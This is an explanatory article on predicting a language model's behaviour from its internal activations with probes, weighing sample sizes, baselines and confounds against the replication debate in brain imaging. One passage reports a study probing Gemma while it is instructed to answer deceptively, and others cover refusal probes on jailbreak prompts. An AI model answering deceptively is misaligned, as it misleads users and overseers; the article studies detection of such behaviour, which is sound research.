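# Sample size, baselines and confounds in predicting a language model's behaviour from its internal activations

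## What does it mean to predict a model's behaviour from its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, which anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record. Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, on those recordings while the model stays fixed. Early probes mostly predicted linguistic properties. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), for example, describes classifiers that predict a linguistic property from a model's internal representations. Many newer probes instead predict behaviour, such as whether the model will answer correctly, refuse a request, or give in to a user who disputes a right answer.

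A developer could use a probe that predicts behaviour well to stop an answer that is likely to fail before the model finishes it, or to send a hard question to a stronger model. But the activations from one layer contain thousands of numbers for each prompt, and a study may have only a few hundred labelled prompts. With so few examples, a classifier can easily fit patterns that occur by chance. Neuroscientists had the same problem earlier when they tried to predict behaviour from brain activity.

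### One item, from prompt to prediction

Ashok and May (2025) work through an example in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. The prompt is a biology question about whether osteoclasts (A) deposit bone or (B) resorb it. It ends with "Explanation:", so the model has to write some reasoning before it gives a letter.

The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, first splits the prompt into tokens. A common tokenizer breaks "unhappiness", for example, into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector, which the model's 32 layers revise in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" can lose its animal sense this way if "baseball" came before it. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, and in this model it has 4,096 entries.

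Ashok and May keep one activation per item, the output of layer 18 at the final colon. This last token is a natural choice because only its vector can draw on the whole prompt. The model then writes its explanation and finishes with the letter B, which becomes the item's label whether or not it is correct. After repeating this for thousands of questions, the researchers have a table in which each row holds one item's 4,096 numbers and its label. They train the probe on some rows and score it on others.

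The activations are recorded before the model produces any output, but by then the network may already have in effect determined the response, as *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) points out.

### Linear and neural probes

Write h for the activation. A logistic probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

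Here p is the predicted probability of the behaviour (say, a refusal), w is the vector of weights and b is the constant. With y = 1 for items where the behaviour occurred and y = 0 for the rest, training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the n training items. The first term, the cross-entropy, punishes confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small; Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use such a penalty in their probes for predicting success on maths and coding problems. When there are more than two possible labels, the probe has one set of weights per label and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

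An even simpler linear probe needs no search. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) averages the model's activations on questions it answered correctly, averages those on questions it answered wrongly, and uses the difference between the two averages as w. A new item's score is its position along that direction.

A neural probe adds at least one layer between the activations and the prediction: p = σ(v·g(Uh + c) + b), where U and c produce a set of intermediate values, g is a simple nonlinear function such as "replace negative numbers by zero", and v weights the results. It can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, but it has far more adjustable numbers to learn. For Llama 3.1 8B, a neural probe with 100 intermediate units has about 410,000, compared with 4,097 for a logistic probe. *On the data requirements of probing*, a 2022 paper, notes that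 larger probes need more training data and may learn the task themselves, in which case a high score reflects the probe's ability more than the model's activations.

Researchers often compare probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If a refusal probe gives two refused prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two answered prompts scores of 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5. On maths questions put to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.64 from a linear probe and 0.76 from a neural one. On coding problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe did better, with 0.91 against the neural probe's 0.56. The neural probe reached 0.89 on the 7B version of that model, which solved about as few of the problems, so the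 0.56 may reflect an unlucky training run.

Researchers also have to choose the layer and the token. Lugoloobi and colleagues do this by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the data and testing on the rest. With 1,000 items and five folds, the probe trains on 800 items and predicts the other 200, repeating this five times so that each item is tested once. Related items should stay in the same fold. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) groups its folds by passage, so that a probe can't score well just because the same passage appeared in training.

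### What the early-warning probes achieved

Ashok and May wanted to save computation by using a probe to predict the answer a model would reach after its explanation, without generating the explanation. They tried this on 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact verification, with at most 50,000 items from each for training and validation.

Raw accuracy varied a good deal between datasets, so the probe abstained when its confidence fell below a cut-off. This was the lowest cut-off at which the remaining predictions matched the model's behaviour at least 90% of the time on a validation set. When the probe abstained, the model generated a full answer. The method reduced inference compute by 65% on average, and the largest loss of accuracy on any dataset was 1.34 percentage points. On multiple-choice and sentiment datasets that the probe had not trained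 on, the average reduction was 81% and the average loss of accuracy was 2.3 points.

The same recipe gave warnings about other behaviours:

- Refusal. On two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable, the probe made a confident prediction for 15% and 44% of items. On WildJailbreak, a mix of malicious and benign requests, it did so for 83%. More than 90% of these predictions matched what the model did.
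- Format failures. When the prompt asked for JSON, a structured data format, confident predictions were right at least 84% of the time. They covered a little over 8% of items on two datasets and none on a third. Failures to produce exactly three bullet points were easier to foresee.
- Low confidence. Here the probe typically committed itself on about 4% of items. One version of the test used perplexity, a measure of how little probability the model gave to its own words, and kept only the top and bottom quarters of the scores. That is an easier job than sorting the full range.

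Ashok and May also found that predictions got worse as the model's outputs got longer, though the correlation was only about −0.06. Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and whether middle or late layers worked best depended on the dataset. When the probe had to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, its accuracy was close to random. They suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge the model lacks.

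Later results make that explanation look too broad. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted from the question alone whether six models would answer trivia correctly, although their probes failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on maths and reached an AUROC of 0.84 on GSM8K for one small model. The question format may explain part of the disagreement. Ashok and May reduced every question to two options, so a model that guesses is right half the time, and no probe can predict which guesses will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice for this reason.

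The refusal figures call for caution for two further reasons. First, Ashok and May compare their probes only with chance. A stronger baseline would be a simpler predictor that has less information than the probe, such as question length, and the probe ought to beat it. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, answering maths questions in a single attempt, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.73 from length alone and 0.68 from the linear probe. Second, the probes may be predicting a confound, which is a property that varies with the behaviour, instead of the behaviour itself. In WildJailbreak the model should refuse the malicious prompts, so a probe that only detects malicious wording will predict most refusals.

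### Decoding, predicting and showing use

The WildJailbreak case depends on the difference between decoding a property of the prompt, such as its malice or topic, and predicting what the model will do in response. Whenever the model errs, a correct reading of the prompt gives the wrong prediction of the model's behaviour.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two kinds of probe on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model picks. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the correct option 56.7% of the time, while the probe for the correct option identified it 76.3% of the time. Across the benchmarks, the probes for the model's choice were often more than 90% accurate. So one activation can contain information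 about both the correct answer and the wrong answer the model is about to give.

Some of the probe's gain over the model's own answers could come from regularities in the correct answers it was trained on, rather than from anything the model "knew". On the BBQ bias questions, for example, about half of the correct answers are "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%. A probe could produce much of that increase just by learning how common the answer is.

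A third aim is to show that the model uses the information, which requires an intervention. Park and colleagues altered the activations so that the part tied to the model's choice lined up with the part tied to the correct answer, and accuracy rose. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features behind a truth probe with those that affect the model's answers, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to answer deceptively. They split each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how strongly the model's true-or-false output responded to it. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both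 flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The three groups kept this order across five random seeds and on held-out statements, but all these results come from one model.

Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in decoding brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe work in which a classifier identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from area V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. Decoding accuracy therefore doesn't show which region the brain relies on most to process motion. They also argue that predicting behaviour from a region's activity doesn't show that the brain uses the decoded information, which may only correlate with what the brain does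 use.

An early-warning system does not need proof that the model uses the signal it monitors. A signal that is only correlated with refusals will still predict them as long as the correlation holds.

### Training items, test items and models

"Sample size" can mean three numbers in this field. One is the number of training items, which affects how well the probe learns its weights. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 were often enough. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, using the difference-of-averages probe, got robust results from as few as 160 items, and 2,560 items worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

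The precision of a probe's measured score depends on the number of test items, not the number of training items. Suppose a probe makes predictions for only 4% of 1,000 test items, and 36 of those 40 predictions are right. The score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at that level, runs from about 77% to 96%.

Effect size is the strength of a relation, regardless of whether it is statistically significant. A refusal rate that rises from 50% to 60% has the same effect size in a study of 50 prompts as in one of 5,000. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the sample needed for 80% power at about 393 items per group when the gap is roughly as large as the one between 50% and 60%.

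Testing more models shows better whether a finding holds beyond the model that produced it, but most studies test very few. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to warn that a model was about to get stuck in a repetitive loop. On Llama and Apertus, the alarm came before most of the loops began. On Mistral, the probes still detected 99% of the loops, but the first alarm typically came after the loop had begun. A study of Llama alone would have missed this, however many items it used. Ashok and May test more models than many studies do, adding 3B and 70B versions of Llama and two models from other families.

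Even six models are too few to answer most questions about differences between models. In the *Agentic Scaffolding* study, a correlation across six models was −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

### Brain scans and activations

Brain-imaging researchers call the equivalent procedure decoding. They use it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields using sensors around the head. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, recorded 20 volunteers with 160 magnetoencephalography sensors, for 1,536 trials each, and trained classifiers to tell from the signal whether a picture showed something animate. The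 volunteers answered by pressing a button. The researchers swapped the buttons between blocks because a classifier could otherwise have detected the finger movement instead of the brain's response to the picture.

Another kind of study, the brain-wide association study, treats each person as one row of data and predicts a trait such as a cognitive score. A participant therefore corresponds to something different in each of the two designs.

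| | Decoding within one brain | Brain-wide association study | Probe on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | voxels or sensors | links between brain regions | hidden units, the entries of an activation |
| One row of data | a trial | a participant | an item |
| Label | the picture shown or the response given | a trait or test score | what the model did |
| Testing wider reach takes | more participants | other groups of people | more models |

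Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations most resembles predicting from brain signals in its statistics. Both involve many features, fewer rows, and a classifier that will use whatever separates the labels. The measurements differ. Brain signals are noisy, so Grootswagers and colleagues averaged four trials at a time before classifying. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* that, with 200 participants, lengthening the scan from 14 to 58 minutes raised the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores from 0.33 to 0.40. Language models have no counterpart to scan time, because a second pass over the same prompt returns the same activation, up to rounding.

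Researchers can also test language models on many items quickly. Brain-wide association studies typically need thousands of participants, and recruiting each one costs money. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran six models on about 109,000 questions in roughly 160 hours of processor time. Researchers can also rerun a model at will, change any part of it, or run the same analysis on a copy with random weights, a comparison that isn't possible with a volunteer's brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists full access, arbitrary interventions and the random-weights comparison among the field's advantages over other sciences.

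Some noise remains in the label because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates from 50 runs per prompt for the smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of the estimate is 0.07 with 50 runs and 0.22 with five. The rank correlation between their linear probes' predictions and the estimated success rates was 0.64 for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and 0.40 to 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B. The noisier labels may account for part of that gap.

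## What did brain imaging learn about small samples?

For about 30 years, researchers have scanned groups of people to find features of the brain that correlate with intelligence, anxiety and other traits. An hour of MRI scanning costs about $1,000, so the groups tended to be small. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median imaging study has about 25 participants. Other teams could not replicate many of the links between brains and traits that such studies reported.

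Button and colleagues warned neuroscientists about small studies in 2013. They estimated that 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies of one question) had a median statistical power of 21%. A study with that power misses a real effect about four times in five. *Power-up*, a reanalysis of the same 730 studies, found that they fall into several groups, so a single median describes them poorly.

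Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links, of which 100 are real, and accept any result with p < 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no link. With 20% power, they detect 20 of the real links. About 45 of the 900 false links also pass, so fewer than a third of the accepted links are real. With 80% power, the share would be 80 out of 125, or nearly two thirds.

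A study's statistical power depends on how strong the effect is, and nobody could accurately measure the strength of links between brains and traits until datasets with thousands of scans existed.

### What 50,000 people's scans showed

Marek and colleagues used three such datasets, covering about 50,000 people in total. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) includes 11,874 children aged 9 to 10 at 21 sites, the Human Connectome Project (HCP) includes 1,200 young adults, and the UK Biobank includes 35,735 adults aged 40 to 69. Most of the analysis used the 3,928 children in ABCD who had kept still enough in the scanner, and the other two datasets served as a check.

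The researchers looked at the thickness of the cortex and at functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner. The 394 regions form 77,421 pairs. The researchers correlated the connectivity of each pair and the thickness measures with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background, which came to around 11 million correlations.

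The median absolute correlation was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in new participants was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the trait. Smaller studies had reported correlations above 0.2.

The median is hard to interpret because most of the 11 million possible links probably don't exist. With 3,928 people, noise alone would give a median of about 0.011. Thirion (2022), in *On the statistics of brain/behavior associations*, similarly argues that researchers should study effect sizes on effects that aren't zero. The top of the range is more informative, because noise alone would put the top 1% above about 0.04. The observed figure of 0.06 suggests that some links are real but weak.

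To see why small studies had found stronger links, Marek and colleagues simulated them by drawing random samples from the full data. With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation was plus or minus 0.52. Some samples of that size showed a strong positive link between connectivity and cognitive ability, and others a strong negative one (Askham, 2022, *Power shortages dim results of many neuroimaging studies*). An interval about this wide is expected because the standard error of a small correlation is roughly 1/√(n − 1), or 0.20 for 25 people, and a 99% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

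A link counted as replicated if it was significant, with the same sign, in two separate samples of equal size. This happened only about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people per sample and 25% of the time with 1,964. Because the link must be significant in both samples, the replication rate is roughly the square of the power, so 25% corresponds to a power of about one half.

Even these figures may be too favourable. In *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) point out that Marek and colleagues drew their simulated studies from one large dataset, treating it as if it were the whole population. If a correlation in the full dataset is large by luck, it will tend to be large in those samples too. Burns and colleagues ran the same procedure on random numbers for 1,000 imaginary people and got a power of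 63%, when the correct figure was 5%. The bias mostly disappears if the samples are no bigger than a tenth of the full dataset. They conclude that studies testing one link at a time need tens of thousands of people.

### Why significant results from small samples are too large

If a true correlation is 0.06, estimates from individual studies will vary around 0.06 by chance, and the errors will average out over many studies. But in a study of 25 people, a correlation is significant only if it is at least 0.40 in either direction. Chance error must therefore raise the estimate by at least 0.34 or lower it by at least 0.46. As a result, every significant correlation is more than six times the true size, and about one in five has the wrong sign.

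Significant results are much more likely to be published, so the literature contains mostly inflated estimates, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If researchers published everything, a reader could average the estimates and get close to 0.06.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the inflation worse. A researcher who tests tens of thousands of links expects thousands of false positives at p < 0.05, so the usual correction is to require a much smaller p-value. Marek and colleagues used thresholds down to p < 0.0000001. A stricter threshold excludes most false positives, but it also requires a larger estimate for a real link to count as significant, and the estimates that pass are the ones chance has inflated most. The table shows this effect for the same true correlation of 0.06, using a standard approximation.

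| People | Threshold | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | p < 0.05 | 0.40 | 6% | 0.46 |
| 200 | p < 0.05 | 0.14 | 13% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | p < 0.05 | 0.06 | 47% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | p < 0.0000001 | 0.17 | 0.03% | 0.17 |
| 4,000 | p < 0.05 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | p < 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 6% | 0.09 |

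With 1,000 people, the average overestimate rises from about 45% to nearly 200% under the stricter threshold. Marek and colleagues calculated that detecting the top 1% of links with 80% power requires 2,200 people at p < 0.05 and 9,500 at the stricter threshold.

Inflated estimates also lead later studies to use too few people. A second team that trusted the 0.46 in the first row would calculate that 35 people give 80% power. It would then most likely find no significant link and conclude that none exists.

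Small samples can also mislead about where an effect is. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated two versions of a brain slice with 4,713 voxels. In one, 72% of the voxels correlated weakly with a personality trait (0.05 to 0.14). In the other, 3.8% correlated very strongly (0.61 to 0.80). Samples of 30 people from the weak, widespread version showed a few strong spots and looked much like samples from the other version. Even with 150 people, a study detected less than 9% of the correlated voxels. Yet every simulated study found at least one, so each had a result to report. Real data from the Human Connectome Project looked more like the weak, widespread version.

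The same could happen to someone who ranks a language model's hidden units by how well each one alone predicts refusal on a few dozen prompts. A signal spread thinly over thousands of units would seem to come from only a handful.

### The dispute over cross-validation

A probe combines many hidden units, so its closest counterpart in the work of Marek and colleagues is their multivariate analysis, in which a model predicts a trait from many brain features together. It did better than single links. For crystallised intelligence (roughly, a person's acquired knowledge), predicted and actual scores in new people had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single link. But averaged across methods and traits, the correlation was 0.46 in the sample used to build the model and 0.17 in new people. Marek and colleagues took this gap as further evidence that small samples inflate results.

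Thirion suspected that the higher figure might be overfitting. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS stands for brain-wide association studies), Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) checked the code and found that Marek and colleagues had scored each model on the same people it was trained on. A flexible model can fit its training data even when there is nothing to learn. When Spisak and colleagues shuffled the trait scores to remove any real relation, scoring this way still gave a correlation of about 0.5. Cross-validation brought the average back to zero, so a small study that cross-validates properly would not report such inflated figures.

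Spisak and colleagues then asked how many people such a study needs. They used functional connectivity from the HCP to predict six measures, including age, and required both 80% power and an 80% chance of replication. Their preferred method was ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty that keeps its weights small, much as the penalty in a logistic probe does.

- Age, cognitive ability and fluid intelligence (reasoning on new problems) needed 75 to 150 people.
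- Episodic memory and cognitive flexibility needed fewer than 400.
- Inhibition, the ability to ignore distracting information, replicated with 375 people but still lacked power with 500.

With the algorithm Marek and colleagues had used, only three of the six measures succeeded with fewer than 500 people.

Even with cross-validation, small studies give estimates that are right on average but vary widely, so journals that prefer high scores can still publish many that are high by chance. Spisak and colleagues accept this, but using ridge regression, they estimated the resulting inflation at below 10% for every measure except inhibition.

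Marek's group responded in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). They ran the same code on 64 combinations of a brain measure and a trait in ABCD. With 1,000 people for training, 31% of the combinations replicated, compared with 14% with 500 people and none with 75. The strongest combination, predicting cognitive ability from connectivity, needed 400 children in total to replicate, half of them for testing, and the correlation was about 40% lower than in the HCP.

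The two datasets differ in important ways. The HCP used one scanner and recorded an hour of resting activity from each young adult, while ABCD used scanners from three manufacturers and recorded 20 minutes from each child. Apart from age, Spisak and colleagues chose to predict only scores on cognitive tests, which tend to be correlated, while the reply included mental health, which is harder to predict.

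On inflation, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues argue that a cross-validated score is already an estimate for new people, so it is bound to agree with the score in a replication sample. Spisak and colleagues' models overfit their training data just as much as the originals. The argument is correct, but it also means that the fall from 0.46 to 0.17 is weak evidence of what a careful small study would report.

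Their more serious worry is how researchers use cross-validation in practice. Trying many analyses and keeping the best one inflates the scores again. Published multivariate studies have mostly reported correlations from 0.25 to 0.9, with the highest in the smallest samples. This pattern looks more like training scores than scores on new people, even though cross-validation is supposed to be standard. In a competition to detect autism from brain scans, cross-validated scores kept rising the longer the teams worked with the data, and the models with the best of these scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

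Small samples can also push scores down. A model trained on few people learns poor weights, so its score on held-out people understates how well a model could predict from brain data. Averaging the scores from 1,000 small studies doesn't fix this, because each study trained a poor model. A cross-validated score from 75 people is a fair estimate for a model trained on about 75 people, but is probably too low for one trained on 5,000. Likewise, the score of a probe trained on a few dozen prompts is probably too low for a probe trained on many more.

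The two groups ended up disagreeing less than their titles suggest. Spisak and colleagues accept that studies of single links need large samples, that very small effects are hard to replicate even with thousands of people, and that researchers should not generalise too far from a few traits in one high-quality dataset. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues accept that a minority of effects replicate in smaller samples. They also say that drawing repeated samples from one dataset, as both groups did, overestimates how well a result would replicate in a new dataset.

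The remaining disagreement is partly about priorities. Spisak and colleagues want researchers to look for large effects in small, careful studies and then scale up the promising ones, because requiring thousands of people would rule out new methods and rare conditions. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues reply that smaller studies miss too much. In their data, cutting the sample from 1,000 people to 500 loses 55% of the effects that would have replicated.

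Later studies are compatible with both positions. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* used a type of scan that traces the brain's wiring and found that predictions for 21 of 58 traits and states replicated in the HCP with at most 425 people in the first sample. The predictions that needed more than 400 people explained less than 2% of the variance, too little to be of much practical use. *From maps to models*, which examined predictions from brain activity during tasks, found that power was well below 80% for most tasks even with 100 participants. The stronger effects seem to be detectable with a few hundred people, but seldom with a few dozen.

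### Why the second dataset has to be large too

Both groups want researchers to confirm their models on people whose data wasn't used in training. The strictest version is external validation, which uses a dataset that someone else collected. It involves two sample sizes, but the usual power formulas account for only one.

Training on more people improves the model's weights, which strengthens the correlation in the second dataset. Having more people in the second dataset lets researchers measure that correlation more precisely. Suppose a model trained on a small group predicts a trait in new people with a true correlation of 0.2. A test on 108 people then has about a 55% chance of detecting the correlation (its power). If more training data raised the correlation to 0.3, the power with 108 people would be 89%. If the correlation stayed at 0.2, the test would need about 194 people to reach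 80% power.

The figure of 108 comes from a Yale study led by Matthew Rosenblatt and described in Locklear (2024), *In probing brain-behavior nexus, big datasets are better*. The study found that external validations had used a median of 129 people for training and 108 for testing. Those numbers were enough for age, which is easy to predict from the brain. But a study of that size had a 51% chance of missing a medium-sized effect, such as the one for working memory, and a 91% chance of missing a weak one, such as the one for attention problems.

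In *Power and reproducibility in the external validation of brain-phenotype predictions* (2024), Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated more than 900 million studies, varying the sample sizes of both datasets. Detecting strong effects required a few hundred people in each dataset, and detecting medium and weak ones required hundreds to thousands. The correlation from cross-validation within the first dataset was often within 0.2 of the correlation in the second. This is useful when the first correlation is 0.6, but much less so when it is 0.2, because the true correlation elsewhere could then be zero.

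An external test can therefore fail even when the finding is true, for example because the study used too few people for training or for testing. Similarly, if a probe study trains on nearly all its labelled prompts and holds out only 50, readers can't be sure whether a failed test means that the finding is false or that the test set was too small.

### Within one person and between people

The studies described so far all compare one person with another. Marek and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply to studies that compare the same person's brain at different times, and both sides of the dispute agree. Spisak and colleagues give the example of a pattern of brain activity for physical pain. Researchers trained it on as few as 20 people, and it worked in more than 600 others from 20 independent studies, with an average effect of 2.3 standard deviations. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues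 note that studies of this kind have succeeded with a single participant.

One reason is that people differ in many lasting ways, including the shape of their brains, their age, and how they use a rating scale. In a comparison between people, these differences add noise or get mistaken for the trait. They don't affect a comparison within one person because they are the same on every trial. An experimenter can also produce large changes within a person, for example by switching from a warm stimulus to a painful one, but can't set a person's intelligence. Within-person studies also get more data from the same number of people. If 20 people complete 100 trials each, a study of differences between people has 20 rows of data, while a study of differences within them has 2,000. The number of people then limits only the claim that the result holds for people in general.

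Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, compared the two designs directly. They gave 161 volunteers brief painful laser pulses on the hand, asked them to rate the pain from 0 to 100 after each pulse, and recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. The volunteers repeated the session four weeks later. The researchers then tested the resulting models on a separate group of 111 people.

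The best models of differences between people explained 14–17% of the variance in average pain ratings and still worked when the same volunteers returned. They explained essentially none of it in a new group, though that group received pulses adjusted to each person, which may have changed how people differed from one another. Models of how one person's ratings varied from trial to trial explained only about 8% of the variance, but they worked both four weeks later and in the new group. A within-person effect can therefore be smaller than a between-person one and still be easier to reproduce. Models of how a person's ratings changed from one session to the next explained more, 25–27%, but couldn't be tested in the new group, which had only one session.

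Probing a single language model mostly resembles a within-person study, because there is one network with fixed weights and the researcher can choose prompts that produce very different behaviour. Marek and colleagues' call for thousands of people is therefore not a reason to require thousands of prompts.

The effects are often larger as well. If the scores follow bell curves and both outcomes are equally common, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59. The linear probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GPT-OSS-20B, one of their weaker results, reached an AUROC of 0.64, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Distinguishing that correlation from chance with 80% power takes around 130 test items, compared with about 2,200 for a correlation of 0.06.

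Tiemann and colleagues could study how a person's response to the same laser pulse varied, because the brain was in a different state each time. A language model's activation for a given prompt doesn't vary, so a probe that reads it before the answer begins can only learn differences between prompts. Prompts differ in lasting ways, as people do. Some are longer, some are about medicine, and some contain the word "bomb". The choice of prompts can therefore bring back the confounds that a within-person design removes.

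Researchers also have to decide what counts as one observation. The 500 tokens a model writes in one run are not 500 independent observations. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) treats each random seed, meaning one run with its own random choices, as a single observation and tests each model separately.

In a study of how language models differ from one another, each model counts as one participant, as each person did in the work of Marek and colleagues. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared 79 models. It had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.31, or at least 0.45 after a strict correction for 63 tests. It would probably have missed a correlation across models as weak as the strongest replicated correlation between brains and traits.

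## How many test items does a trustworthy score need?

A probe's test score is an estimate. If researchers tested the same probe on new prompts of the same kind, the score would be slightly higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

### The error of a single score

For accuracy, the standard error is

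SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. If a probe is right 75% of the time on 100 items, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points and the 95% interval extends 8.5 points each way. With 1,000 items it extends 2.7 points, and with 10,000 items 0.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers print the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

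The formula works poorly with few items and accuracy close to 100%. For 36 correct predictions out of 40, it gives an interval from 81% to 99%. The earlier range for this example, 77% to 96%, is a Wilson interval, which is more reliable in such cases.

AUROC needs a different formula because it compares pairs of items. A test set with 50 positive and 50 negative items contains 2,500 pairs, but they aren't 2,500 independent observations, since one positive item with an odd score affects 50 of them. Hanley and McNeil published the usual approximation in 1982:

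SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of positive items and n₀ is the number of negative items. Q₁ is the probability that two random positive items both score above one random negative item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive item scores above two random negative items.

For an AUROC of 0.75, A² is 0.5625, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643. With 50 items of each kind, the numerator is 0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804, or about 5.96. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.049. The table repeats this calculation for other test sets. Its last column shows the lowest score that differs significantly from chance at the 5% level.

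| Positive items | Negative items | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.75 | Lowest significant AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.092 | 0.57–0.93 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.090 | 0.57–0.93 | 0.68 |
| 34 | 3,366 | 0.049 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.60 |

The number of items in the rarer class limits the precision. With 10 positive items, the interval extends about 0.18 each way, and adding 900 negative items hardly changes it. If a model refuses only 1% of prompts, a test needs about 3,400 prompts to be as precise as one with 50 refusals and 50 answers. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used the formula to check whether 193 patients were enough. With 41 of them expected to have the rarer form of the disease and an expected AUROC of 0.75, the interval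 ran from 0.66 to 0.84. Even with 193 patients, that is only slightly narrower than the interval from 100 evenly divided items.

Researchers can gain more by looking for further examples of the rare behaviour than by adding ordinary prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on how common each class is, so a test set may contain more refusals than normal use produces, provided they are refusals of the same kind. However, a balanced test set will overstate the share of a probe's alarms that are correct, because that share falls as the behaviour becomes rarer.

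The Hanley-McNeil formula also tends to make intervals slightly too narrow. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) corrects this by subtracting one from each class size in the denominator, with a further adjustment for tied scores. Subtracting one widens the interval from ±0.176 to ±0.186 for 10 positive and 990 negative items, but makes no visible difference for 500 of each.

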